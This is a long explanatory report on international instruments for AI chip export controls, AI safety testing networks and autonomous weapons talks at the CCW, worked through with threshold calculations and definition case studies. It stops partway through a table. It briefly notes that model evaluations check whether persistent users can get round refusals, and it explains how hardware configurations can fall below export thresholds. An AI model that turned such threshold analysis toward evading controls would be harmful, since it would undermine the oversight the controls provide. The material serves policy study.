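# International instruments on AI chip exports, AI safety testing and military AI, and the terms they share

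## What these instruments are and what their terms do

States have made three separate sets of international instruments on artificial intelligence (AI). The first consists of export controls, which restrict who may buy the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. In the second, government testing bodies cooperate on ways to test the most capable models. The third concerns military AI, mainly weapons that can attack a target without a human decision on that target. "Instrument" here means any text through which states commit themselves or coordinate, from a binding treaty to a declaration that governments only endorse.

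Agreement in all three fields has often depended on a few words: whether a computer counts as "dual-use", whether a testing body works on "safety", and whether states will "negotiate" or only continue to discuss. Understanding why diplomats spend weeks on such words requires some knowledge of the technology, the forms an instrument can take, and what a single term can change in it.

### The technology

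An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications at the same time. Neural networks, the software behind current AI models, consist largely of such multiplications and can often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers where a physics simulation needs 64-bit ones. Developers train a large model on thousands of linked chips. Officials can control these chips at the border because they are physical goods that someone has to ship, and each has a manufacturer, a buyer and a data sheet of measurable speeds, whereas anyone who holds a model's files can send a copy over the internet. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments can restrict most of the supply. Their control is incomplete because smugglers can move small, valuable goods and customers abroad can rent computing time on chips that never leave the exporting country.

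Chips are also a standard example of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The same processor can analyse hospital scans or help to design a missile. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a regime of 42 states that agrees export control lists, keeps two lists for this reason. Its Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks and warships. Its dual-use list covers items ranging from special materials to lasers, with separate categories for electronics and computers. The dual-use list has to rely on technical parameters because a computer's purpose cannot be determined from its appearance.

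Testing or evaluating a model means giving it a structured set of tasks and scoring the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether a persistent user can get round the refusal. The score also depends on the wording of the prompts, the language, the tools and time available, and how the evaluator marks the answers. Two competent laboratories can therefore test the same model and report different results, which is a practical reason for governments to want common methods. Success in a test proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it if the testers ask in a different way.

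Military AI includes more than weapons. Decision-support systems sift satellite images, intercepted signals or supply data and suggest a target or a course of action to a commander, who decides. Other software steers a drone, or keeps a weapon on a target that a person has picked. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Once someone has activated it, according to a guide by the Turkish news outlet Anews, it can start attacks based on sensor data and preset target characteristics, so the operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when. Not all such weapons use AI, and many military drones leave targeting to a remote pilot. There is no sharp line between decision support and autonomous weapons, because a commander with a few seconds to approve a computer's suggestion is formally in charge, but it is doubtful how much he or she decides.

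International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies across this whole range. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree on whether these general duties are enough for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has pressed for new rules, arguing that it is difficult to predict and limit what such weapons will do.

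### The forms, and what each obliges a state to do

A treaty is the strongest form of international instrument. Department of Justice Canada defines it as a legally binding written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A state that joins a treaty has a duty to the other parties to carry it out, and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The treaty that matters most for military AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, the forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it.

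The Wassenaar Arrangement is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on control lists, which take their legal force from each member's own export law, under which a company needs a licence to sell a listed item abroad. The WTO (World Trade Organization) describes the group's decisions as "politically binding", and no court enforces them. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, each state has sole responsibility for permitting or refusing a transfer. A member could therefore adopt every entry on the lists and still license a sale that its neighbours would refuse. Members do have to report to each other every six months on arms transfers, and on transfers and denials of certain dual-use goods to destinations outside the group. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* profile notes that a voluntary association like this has no formal mechanism to enforce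 compliance.

Governments that want to commit to less can endorse a declaration. Samoa Ombudsman's *Key definitions* (2022) notes that drafters of human rights texts often choose the word "declaration" to signal aspirations without binding obligations. Much of the diplomacy on AI has taken this form, as in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced models, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy of the same year, and the documents from the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. A government endorses such a text by adding its name, and no parliament needs to ratify it. A government that later ignores the text breaks no law, though it may lose some credibility with the others.

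Declarations usually represent a chosen or self-selected group. A UN General Assembly resolution can claim to represent more states, because all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopts a resolution by a majority of those present and voting, or by two-thirds on what the UN Charter calls important questions, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* entry lists as including recommendations on peace and security. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* page states that these resolutions are recommendations and do not bind member states. Their weight is political, and Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) attributes it to the Assembly's universal membership. A large majority also makes it harder for a proposal's opponents to claim that the world is undecided.

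The last form, the technical network, hardly involves states as such. In November 2024 the safety institutes and similar offices of nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work on testing. Its mission statement (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its four priorities. Each priority opens with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it would be hard to accuse a member of a breach for keeping all its test results to itself. The loose wording also let offices with different legal mandates join at once, without waiting for a foreign ministry to settle what they were allowed to promise.

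Lawyers cannot always easily tell whether a text is binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, took up the question because states now use non-binding agreements widely. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents a provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee included "as such" because a non-binding text may still have legal relevance, for example when lawyers interpret a treaty on the same subject. Domestic law can also give such a text force, as it does with the Wassenaar lists. The committee considers an express statement that a text is not binding "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, but other clauses can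 contradict it.

Where a text contains no such statement, its wording is evidence of whether it is binding. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology or blocks* (Hill, 2024), a treaty lawyer's advice to other officials, lists non-binding substitutes for treaty terms. "Shall" becomes "will", "parties" become "participants", "obligations" become "commitments", and "enter into force" becomes "come into effect". These conventions are not universal, since some governments use "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts and others avoid the title altogether.

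Courts look beyond an instrument's title when deciding whether it is binding. Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) cites a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia that the International Court of Justice treated as a treaty, partly because it contained a clause on entry into force. The report also cites the South China Sea arbitration, in which the tribunal held that states do not create a binding agreement merely by repeating aspirational statements in successive documents. On that reasoning, a government does not become legally bound merely by endorsing similar AI declarations at successive summits.

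### The consensus rule

The CCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement both work by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, because a state with doubts can let a text through by staying silent when the chair asks for objections. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries at the CCW meeting of November 2026 wanted binding rules relatively soon, but opposition from a few military powers was enough to prevent a decision to negotiate them.

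The consensus rule gives the most leverage to the state that least wants an agreement. That state can wait while the others offer it concessions, usually weaker wording. There is still a serious case for the rule. Powerful states stay in a forum where nobody can outvote them, and a limit on weapons means little if the states that build the weapons stay outside it. The case is more practical in export control, where a buyer refused by one country will try the next. The rule also slows decisions, including deletions, since members need consensus even to remove an obsolete entry from the Wassenaar lists.

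States that cannot get consensus have three other options. They can take the proposal to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it, but only as a recommendation. They can act at home, as some Wassenaar members did with controls on quantum computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative records that the 2024 plenary took note of these national measures after the group had failed to agree. Or they can form a plurilateral arrangement, which covers only a chosen group of states. At the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, more than 30 countries joined in fourteen separate statements alongside the communiqué that everyone accepted, each statement committing only its own sponsors.

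### What a term can settle

Some terms determine what an instrument covers. When CCW states revised their protocol on landmines in 1996, they defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Campaigners feared that a government would exempt a mine by claiming it had a different primary purpose. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines omits the word "primarily" from its definition.

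Other terms set a numerical threshold. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group that began in 1987, applies its strictest treatment to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. An official can check a number without guessing at anyone's intentions, but a manufacturer can design around it. India and Russia gave their jointly developed BrahMos missile a stated range of 290 kilometres. Thresholds also become outdated where technology improves quickly, which is a much greater problem with computers than with rockets.

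The strength of a commitment usually depends on its verb. "Must" states a requirement, "should" states a recommendation, and a promise to "consider" a measure requires a state only to think about it. One text can contain commitments of different strengths. The founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) provides that members "will notify" certain licences they have denied. Its wording on common policy is much weaker, with members exchanging information on risks in order to "consider, where necessary, the scope for coordinating" their national controls. Members thus agreed to report refusals to one another, but did not let the group decide what they should refuse. Negotiators can trade strength against scope, so a government that would accept "shall" only for a narrow subject may accept "should" for a broad one.

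Drafters can also use a term to leave a dispute open on purpose. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The classic case is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war, which calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English text has no "the" before "territories", Israel could read it as some of the territories and the Arab states as all of them. The French version fits the second reading more easily. A precise text would probably have failed. Both sides could cite this one, but the argument over its meaning has continued ever since. Negotiators working under a consensus rule are strongly tempted to draft this way, because a phrase with two readings can remove an objection without anyone changing position. It works best when the disputed point is likely to become easier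 or less important with time. If states have to act on the phrase soon, for example to decide whether a particular weapon is lawful, they face the same disagreement again.

### The main instruments

Only one of the main instruments in the three fields is a treaty, and it has no protocol on autonomous weapons.

| Instrument | Year | Form | Participants | Legally binding? | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
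| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 1980 | Treaty with protocols | 128 states parties | Yes; each protocol binds the states that accept it | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Consensus control lists | 42 states | No; members apply the lists through national law | Consensus |
| US export controls on AI chips | 2022 | National regulation | United States, with effects on firms abroad | Yes, on companies, under US law | US government alone |
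| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Endorsed declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | No | Each government chooses whether to endorse |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | Endorsed declaration | States that endorse it | No | Each government chooses whether to endorse |
| REAIM summit documents | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Endorsed declarations | States that endorse each text | No | Each government chooses whether to endorse |
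| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | From 2023 | UN General Assembly resolutions | 193 member states may vote | No | Majority vote; two-thirds on important questions |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | Technical network | Ten founding members | No | No voting rule in the mission statement; members act under their own mandates |

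## 1949 to 2022: how export control lists came to measure computers

Governments controlled computer exports long before anyone made AI chips. In November 1949 the United States and several western European governments agreed to coordinate their restrictions on sales of strategic goods to communist countries. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in 1950 and grew to 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it had no treaty or charter, and a secretariat of about 30 people ran it from an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

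CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, with computers on the industrial list. Any member could veto adding an item or relaxing a control. Members could also veto individual sales, because a government that wanted to let a firm export a listed computer to the Soviet bloc had to ask the other members for an exception. Members accepted this interference in their trade largely because they agreed on who the adversary was.

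In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, CoCom opened a forum on relaxing the restrictions, in which 42 countries took part. At a meeting in Vancouver in April 1993, the US and Russian presidents decided to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, before its members had settled on a successor, but they kept their controls in force in the meantime. A declaration in The Hague on 19 December 1995 established the new regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a nearby town. A plenary adopted its founding document in July 1996.

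Russia, once CoCom's main target, was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China has never belonged to it. The members promised not to direct the arrangement against any state. Each member can in practice veto list revisions because they require consensus, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the absence of such a veto as another difference from CoCom. The members did give up the power to stop one another's sales. A US objection in CoCom could prevent a French firm from shipping a listed computer to Moscow, whereas under Wassenaar the French government alone decides.

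### From proposal to national law

To change the lists, a member government proposes a technical description, which often includes a number. Specialists from the members' ministries and licensing offices negotiate the wording and parameters in the Experts Group. They consider how much the item matters for military capability, whether buyers can get it from countries outside the regime, whether governments can control its export in practice, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. The last criterion favours items that officials can define by measurement. If the experts agree, the proposal goes to the annual plenary in Vienna, usually held in December, which decides by consensus.

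The members then have to change their own laws, and these changes may take effect on different dates, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. Until all members have made the changes, a company may need a licence to export a product from one member state but not from another.

Replacing the formula for measuring computers took about a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, the United States proposed the new formula and threshold in April 2005, after a review in 2004, and the plenary agreed to them in December. US law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the threshold, which he did on 3 February 2006. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) took effect on 24 April. Adding a new technology to the list can take much longer,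 up to three years according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The European Union (EU) has an extra step because all member states apply a common list, Annex I to the EU's dual-use regulation. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the European Commission amends the list, and the Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, which either can extend by another two. The Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as one source of the changes. Those changes entered EU law in November 2025, eleven months after the Wassenaar plenary.

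### Why officials changed the measure

For more than a decade before 2006, governments measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, the processor in many personal computers of the late 1980s, scores about 6 MTOPS. Governments repeatedly raised the export control thresholds as commercial machines overtook them.

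| Decision or rule | Threshold for computers |
|---|---|
| US national security level until 1998 | 260 MTOPS |
| US national security level from 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| US rule of March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS, up from 6,500 |
| Wassenaar plenary of December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) |
| Wassenaar list of 2019 | 29 WT |
| Wassenaar plenary of December 2021 | 70 WT |

The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the threshold in 2002 to match the level governments had agreed multilaterally. The unit of measurement changed in 2005, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. Between 2005 and 2021 the threshold rose 93-fold, doubling about every two and a half years on average.

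Manufacturers objected to the measure as well as to the level. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes their complaint that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, and US officials came to a similar view. CTP included arithmetic on short numbers, which by then even cheap processors did quickly to handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

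CTP also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. US agencies considered vector machines much more valuable for national security work. Officials considered simpler replacements, such as counting a computer's processors, and more complicated ones, such as including the speed of its memory, but these either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

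They settled on arithmetic with numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations use because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. They also considered what buyers could already get elsewhere when they set the new threshold at 0.75 WT. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so controlling machines of that class would have achieved little.

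### Calculating Adjusted Peak Performance

The measure that replaced CTP is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The calculation starts with the number of 64-bit or longer floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can do in one clock cycle. Multiplying this by the number of cycles per second gives the processor's rate, R. Each rate then receives a weight, W, of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and the APP of the computer is the sum over its processors:

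APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second. US officials based the 0.9 weight on their study of applications and benchmark results, while the 0.3 weight was a rough approximation of how other machines compared.

For example, AMD's EPYC 7763, an ordinary server processor, has 64 cores, each of which can do 16 such operations per cycle at up to 3.5 billion cycles per second. Its rate is 64 × 16 × 3.5 billion, or 3.584 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.0752 WT. AMD (2026) publishes the same figure for export compliance. The highest value among AMD's server processors is 5.391 WT.

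The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) controls digital computers with an adjusted peak performance above 70 weighted teraflops (WT), so 13 of AMD's fastest processors would have to work as one computer to exceed the threshold. A lower limit of 24 WT applies to certain software and technology used to develop or produce computers, so a government can allow a computer to be exported without a licence and still control the knowledge needed to make it.

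NVIDIA's H100 card, which became a standard chip for training large AI models, has two 64-bit speeds. The data sheet for the SXM version, made for servers, lists 34 trillion operations per second for the ordinary circuits and 67 trillion for the tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers. NVIDIA (2023) lists 268 and 535 trillion for a server board with eight cards. The formula uses the highest rate theoretically possible, which suggests the tensor-core figure. The right weight is less clear. The Wassenaar definition requires a vector processor to have at least two vector units and eight registers of at least 64 elements each, which fits a classic supercomputer better than a graphics processor. The table therefore uses both speeds and both weights.

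| Product and circuits | 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, ordinary circuits | 34 | 10.2 WT | 30.6 WT | No |
| One H100, tensor cores | 67 | 20.1 WT | 60.3 WT | No |
| Eight H100s, ordinary circuits | 268 | 80.4 WT | 241.2 WT | Yes, if counted together |
| Eight H100s, tensor cores | 535 | 160.5 WT | 481.5 WT | Yes, if counted together |

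A single card stays below the threshold in every case. The eight-card server exceeds it only if its cards count as one computer, and then it does so in every case. Whether a four-card board exceeds the threshold can depend on which speed is used. At the lower weight, its APP is 40.2 WT on its ordinary circuits and 80.4 WT on its tensor cores.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's notes to the formula, processors count together if they are specially designed to gain performance by aggregation, operate simultaneously and share memory. Sharing memory means that any processor can reach any location in it through hardware alone. The direct links between the cards in an Nvidia server may well meet this test. Processors connected by a local area network do not count together, so a company could fill a data centre with thousands of separate servers without creating a controlled "computer" larger than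 one server.

A separate entry covers "electronic assemblies" specially designed to be combined into a computer above the limit. It could apply to a card shipped on its own, in which case a licensing officer would have to decide what the manufacturer designed the card for.

### What the measure misses in AI

APP has a more serious weakness as a measure of AI chips, because it does not count operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which make up most of these chips' work. Neural networks can use such imprecise numbers because a small error in one of a model's billions of values usually has little effect on the output. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, a figure that assumes a technique for skipping zeros. Without that technique, the speed is about half as high, which is still almost 30 times the card's fastest 64-bit rate.

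Because a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a rate of zero under the formula, a company could design a very fast AI chip with an APP of zero. A computer for weather simulation could then need a licence when a much better machine for training language models did not. Leaving out low-precision arithmetic made sense in 2006, when it was mainly useful for sound and video and inflated the scores of cheap processors. It became important for neural networks later. The United States has since used another measure for AI chips, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which counts low-precision arithmetic.

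The Wassenaar list also has an entry for "neural computers", but it does not seem to cover chips like the H100. Its definition requires a device that mimics neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of the connections between its components. Most neural networks in use today are software running on general-purpose parallel processors like the H100, where the connections are numbers in memory that software changes.

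### The agreement of December 2021

Wassenaar members cancelled all their 2020 meetings because of the pandemic and left the 2019 lists in force. They agreed on new changes in December 2021. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) records an increase in the computer threshold from 29 to 70 WT, along with several additions to the lists.

Four of the additions concerned technologies at an early stage. Two were semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond, which can work at higher voltages and temperatures than silicon. The third was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides and reduces leakage. Manufacturers were then adopting this structure for their most advanced chips, and the control applied at the design stage. The fourth was technology for pressure gain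 combustion, a way of burning fuel that can make gas turbines more efficient. The members made this last entry valid for three years.

The United States put the four into law ahead of the other 2021 changes because it classed them as emerging and foundational technologies. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives 15 August 2022 as the effective date for three of them and 14 October for the chip design software. Russia was one of the members that could have blocked the additions in 2021 by objecting. The additions probably passed more easily because the entries were narrow and technical, and because few companies yet had large sales to lose.

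### Russia's objections since 2022

Two months after the plenary, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many other members imposed sanctions on Russia, but they still needed its consent to change the lists. The members have no procedure for expelling a state, and CSIS notes that a proposal to expel one would need the agreement of all 42, including Russia. According to CSIS, Russia values membership for the status it brings and the power to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

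The members have still made some changes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that they adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, and discussed new controls on high-performance electronic equipment in 2023. Even in 2024, when they failed to agree on quantum computers, they updated the entries on intrusion software and network surveillance. The European Commission (2025) explained that the international regimes had made few changes that year because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

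The members negotiate in private, so it is harder to establish which proposals Russia blocked. According to the National Law Review, the Commission's white paper of January 2024 referred to "reports" that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. These reports are consistent with the results but do not show how the other members would have voted. A government with doubts about a proposal had little reason to voice them while Russia was objecting.

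Until the EU found another route in 2025, a Russian objection could also keep an item out of EU law, because amendments to the EU's list have to reflect commitments that its member states have accepted under the international regimes or through treaties. Replacing the Wassenaar Arrangement would be difficult because many governments base their national controls on its lists. CSIS points out that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members, have adopted similar lists.

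The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 made changes in less disputed areas. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates to the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. None of the changes in the statement concerned AI chips or quantum computers, on which many members had by then adopted controls outside the arrangement. The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, with South Korea in the chair, to coincide with the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

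## 2013 to 2023: autonomous weapons talks and the term "human control"

Export control officials can calculate a computer's speed, but no comparable measure exists for how far a person controls a weapon, so governments have to describe the human role in words. Since 2014 the states parties to the CCW have disagreed about which words to use for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Both main candidates predate the talks. The US Department of Defense used "appropriate levels of human judgment" in an internal policy of 2012, and Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" in April 2013.

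### Judgment or control

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

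The directive allows both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force. Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. Autonomous weapons may also use non-lethal means, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. For any other use, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive most of this review, but not the legal part.

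The directive does not define "appropriate" in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation and has no stated minimum. The Department of Defense (2023) kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that changing it would have been very significant, because the phrase was a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a ban, thought the department had missed an opportunity to clarify it.

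Article 36 was responding to British policy. A minister had assured Parliament in March 2013 that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, if its control system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the minister's promise needed more detail. The group did not consider setting certain parameters for a weapon's mission to be sufficient control on its own, since someone always does that.

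The group therefore asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why an object had been suggested as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

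Diplomats and campaigners often shortened "human control over individual attacks" to "human control". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. An off switch might be enough to control a system, but controlling each attack requires someone to know what the weapon is about to strike.

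Militaries can accept "judgment" more easily than "control" because an engineer can exercise judgment during design, and a commander can do so when writing the rules of engagement, long before anyone fires. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does.

### From informal meetings to a group of experts

Autonomous weapons first came up in UN human rights bodies, through a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Angela Kane, then the UN's head of disarmament affairs, recalls in an account for the Carnegie Council that she wanted to move the subject to the General Assembly committee on disarmament. Sixteen countries there supported taking it up in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's system of protocols made it a convenient place for rules on a new weapon.

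According to Reaching Critical Will (2013), a disarmament programme that follows these meetings, on 11 November 2013 the French ambassador proposed a three-day informal meeting. Four days later the states parties agreed to a four-day meeting. UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the mandate as "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS. This wording left open whether such weapons existed, so a government could take part without admitting that it had any. The chair was to report "under his own responsibility", so no state had to agree with the report.

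*Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions as the main point of common ground at the first meeting, in May 2014. The chair's report also recorded that many delegations found the notion useful. Agreement on procedure was already fragile. The chair suggested five days of talks with documentation for 2015, and nobody objected, but the mandate that states adopted allowed ["up to five days"](Reaching Critical Will) and did not mention documentation.

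In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all states parties (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2017). The GGE first met in November 2017 and, like the CCW, works by consensus.

### China's five criteria

Governments were circulating their own definitions of LAWS by April 2018, when 84 countries attended a GGE session. China's working paper, which Lawfare quotes, listed five characteristics of LAWS: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and "evolution", meaning the device learns and expands its own capabilities. On 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) notes that China's proposed ban would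 not have covered their development or production.

The proposal would have required China to give up little, because few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that changes its own functions unpredictably. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

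China (2022) later used the same five characteristics to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The paper refers to weapons with "all of the five", so a weapon must have every one of them to count as unacceptable. It also describes the list as "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could add more conditions and narrow the class further.

### Testing the definitions on a radar-hunting weapon

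A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator can assign one to a set area to strike any radar that emits a signal, which is broadly how Israel's Harpy works. The operator knows what kind of object the munition will hit, but not which one or exactly when.

Under the US directive, this is an autonomous weapon because the munition selects the particular radar after launch. It uses lethal force and does not defend a base or a ship, so it would need the senior officials' approval. If the operator has already located one enemy radar and launches the munition when its seeker will probably detect only that one, the directive classes the munition as semi-autonomous, and it needs no special approval. A government might also claim that "all radars in this area" is a specific target group that the operator has selected.

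Article 36's standard applies to the attack, so whether the munition meets it depends on where and for how long it flies. A short flight over open sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, might pass. Article 36 acknowledged that governments defend some existing anti-missile systems on similar grounds, since the operator understands the sensor and limits where and how long it works. A flight of several hours over a coastal city would probably fail, because the operator could not tell whether a signal would come from an air defence battery or a civilian airport, and would not know who was nearby when the munition struck.

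The munition falls outside China's criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries a sufficient lethal payload | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since a person sets the area and launches it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Not if the operator can call off the attack |
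| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only radars |
| Evolution | It learns and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations | No, its type of target is fixed |

### Whether to define the weapon first

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) treated agreement on a definition and scope as a precondition for discussing anything else. There is a good practical case for this. A government cannot judge what it would give up under a new rule without knowing whether the rule covers its radar-hunting munitions or the anti-missile systems that protect its ships. Officials who buy weapons and lawyers who review them also need to know what is forbidden.

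Supporters of immediate negotiations reply that states can settle the definition and the rule together, as they did with landmines. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomes a working characterization that is almost identical to the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Article 36 considers this a sufficient basis for treaty talks, in which states could refine it and negotiate a legal definition if necessary. If states had to agree on a definition first, the consensus rule would let one reluctant government delay the talks indefinitely by rejecting every draft.

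The United States also thought a definition unnecessary, but it was not trying to start negotiations. Its 2017 paper, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that lawyers write definitions for particular rules, citing "remotely-delivered mine" in the CCW's landmine protocol. It considered it premature to define weapons with a ban in mind, since states had not decided to negotiate a rule. It preferred a list of general characteristics that would not settle which weapons were included. Russia (2018) did offer its defence ministry's working definitions, but it too warned against hasty decisions while technology and attitudes were changing.

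These positions left the talks without a starting point, because China wanted a definition before any discussion of rules, while the United States saw no reason to define weapons for a rule that nobody had agreed to negotiate. The US account of how legal definitions work is persuasive, but it also supports negotiating the definition and the rule together. China's concern about scope is easier to meet if a treaty bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, because a weapon can then fall within the definition without being illegal.

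The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) avoided the choice by discussing "characterisation" instead. A 2018 GGE chair's summary mentions four broad approaches to characterisation. In 2019 the group concluded only that a common understanding of concepts and characteristics "could aid" its further work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

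The GGE could agree on general principles without a definition. It drew up a first set in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. That November the states parties endorsed all eleven, which appear in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). The verbs differ in strength:

| Principle | Content | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | "continues to apply" |
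| (b) | Humans keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons | "must" |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction ensures that weapons can be used lawfully | "should" |
| (d) | States ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | "must" |
| (e) | States determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon | "must" |
| (f) | States consider safeguards against hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation | "should" |
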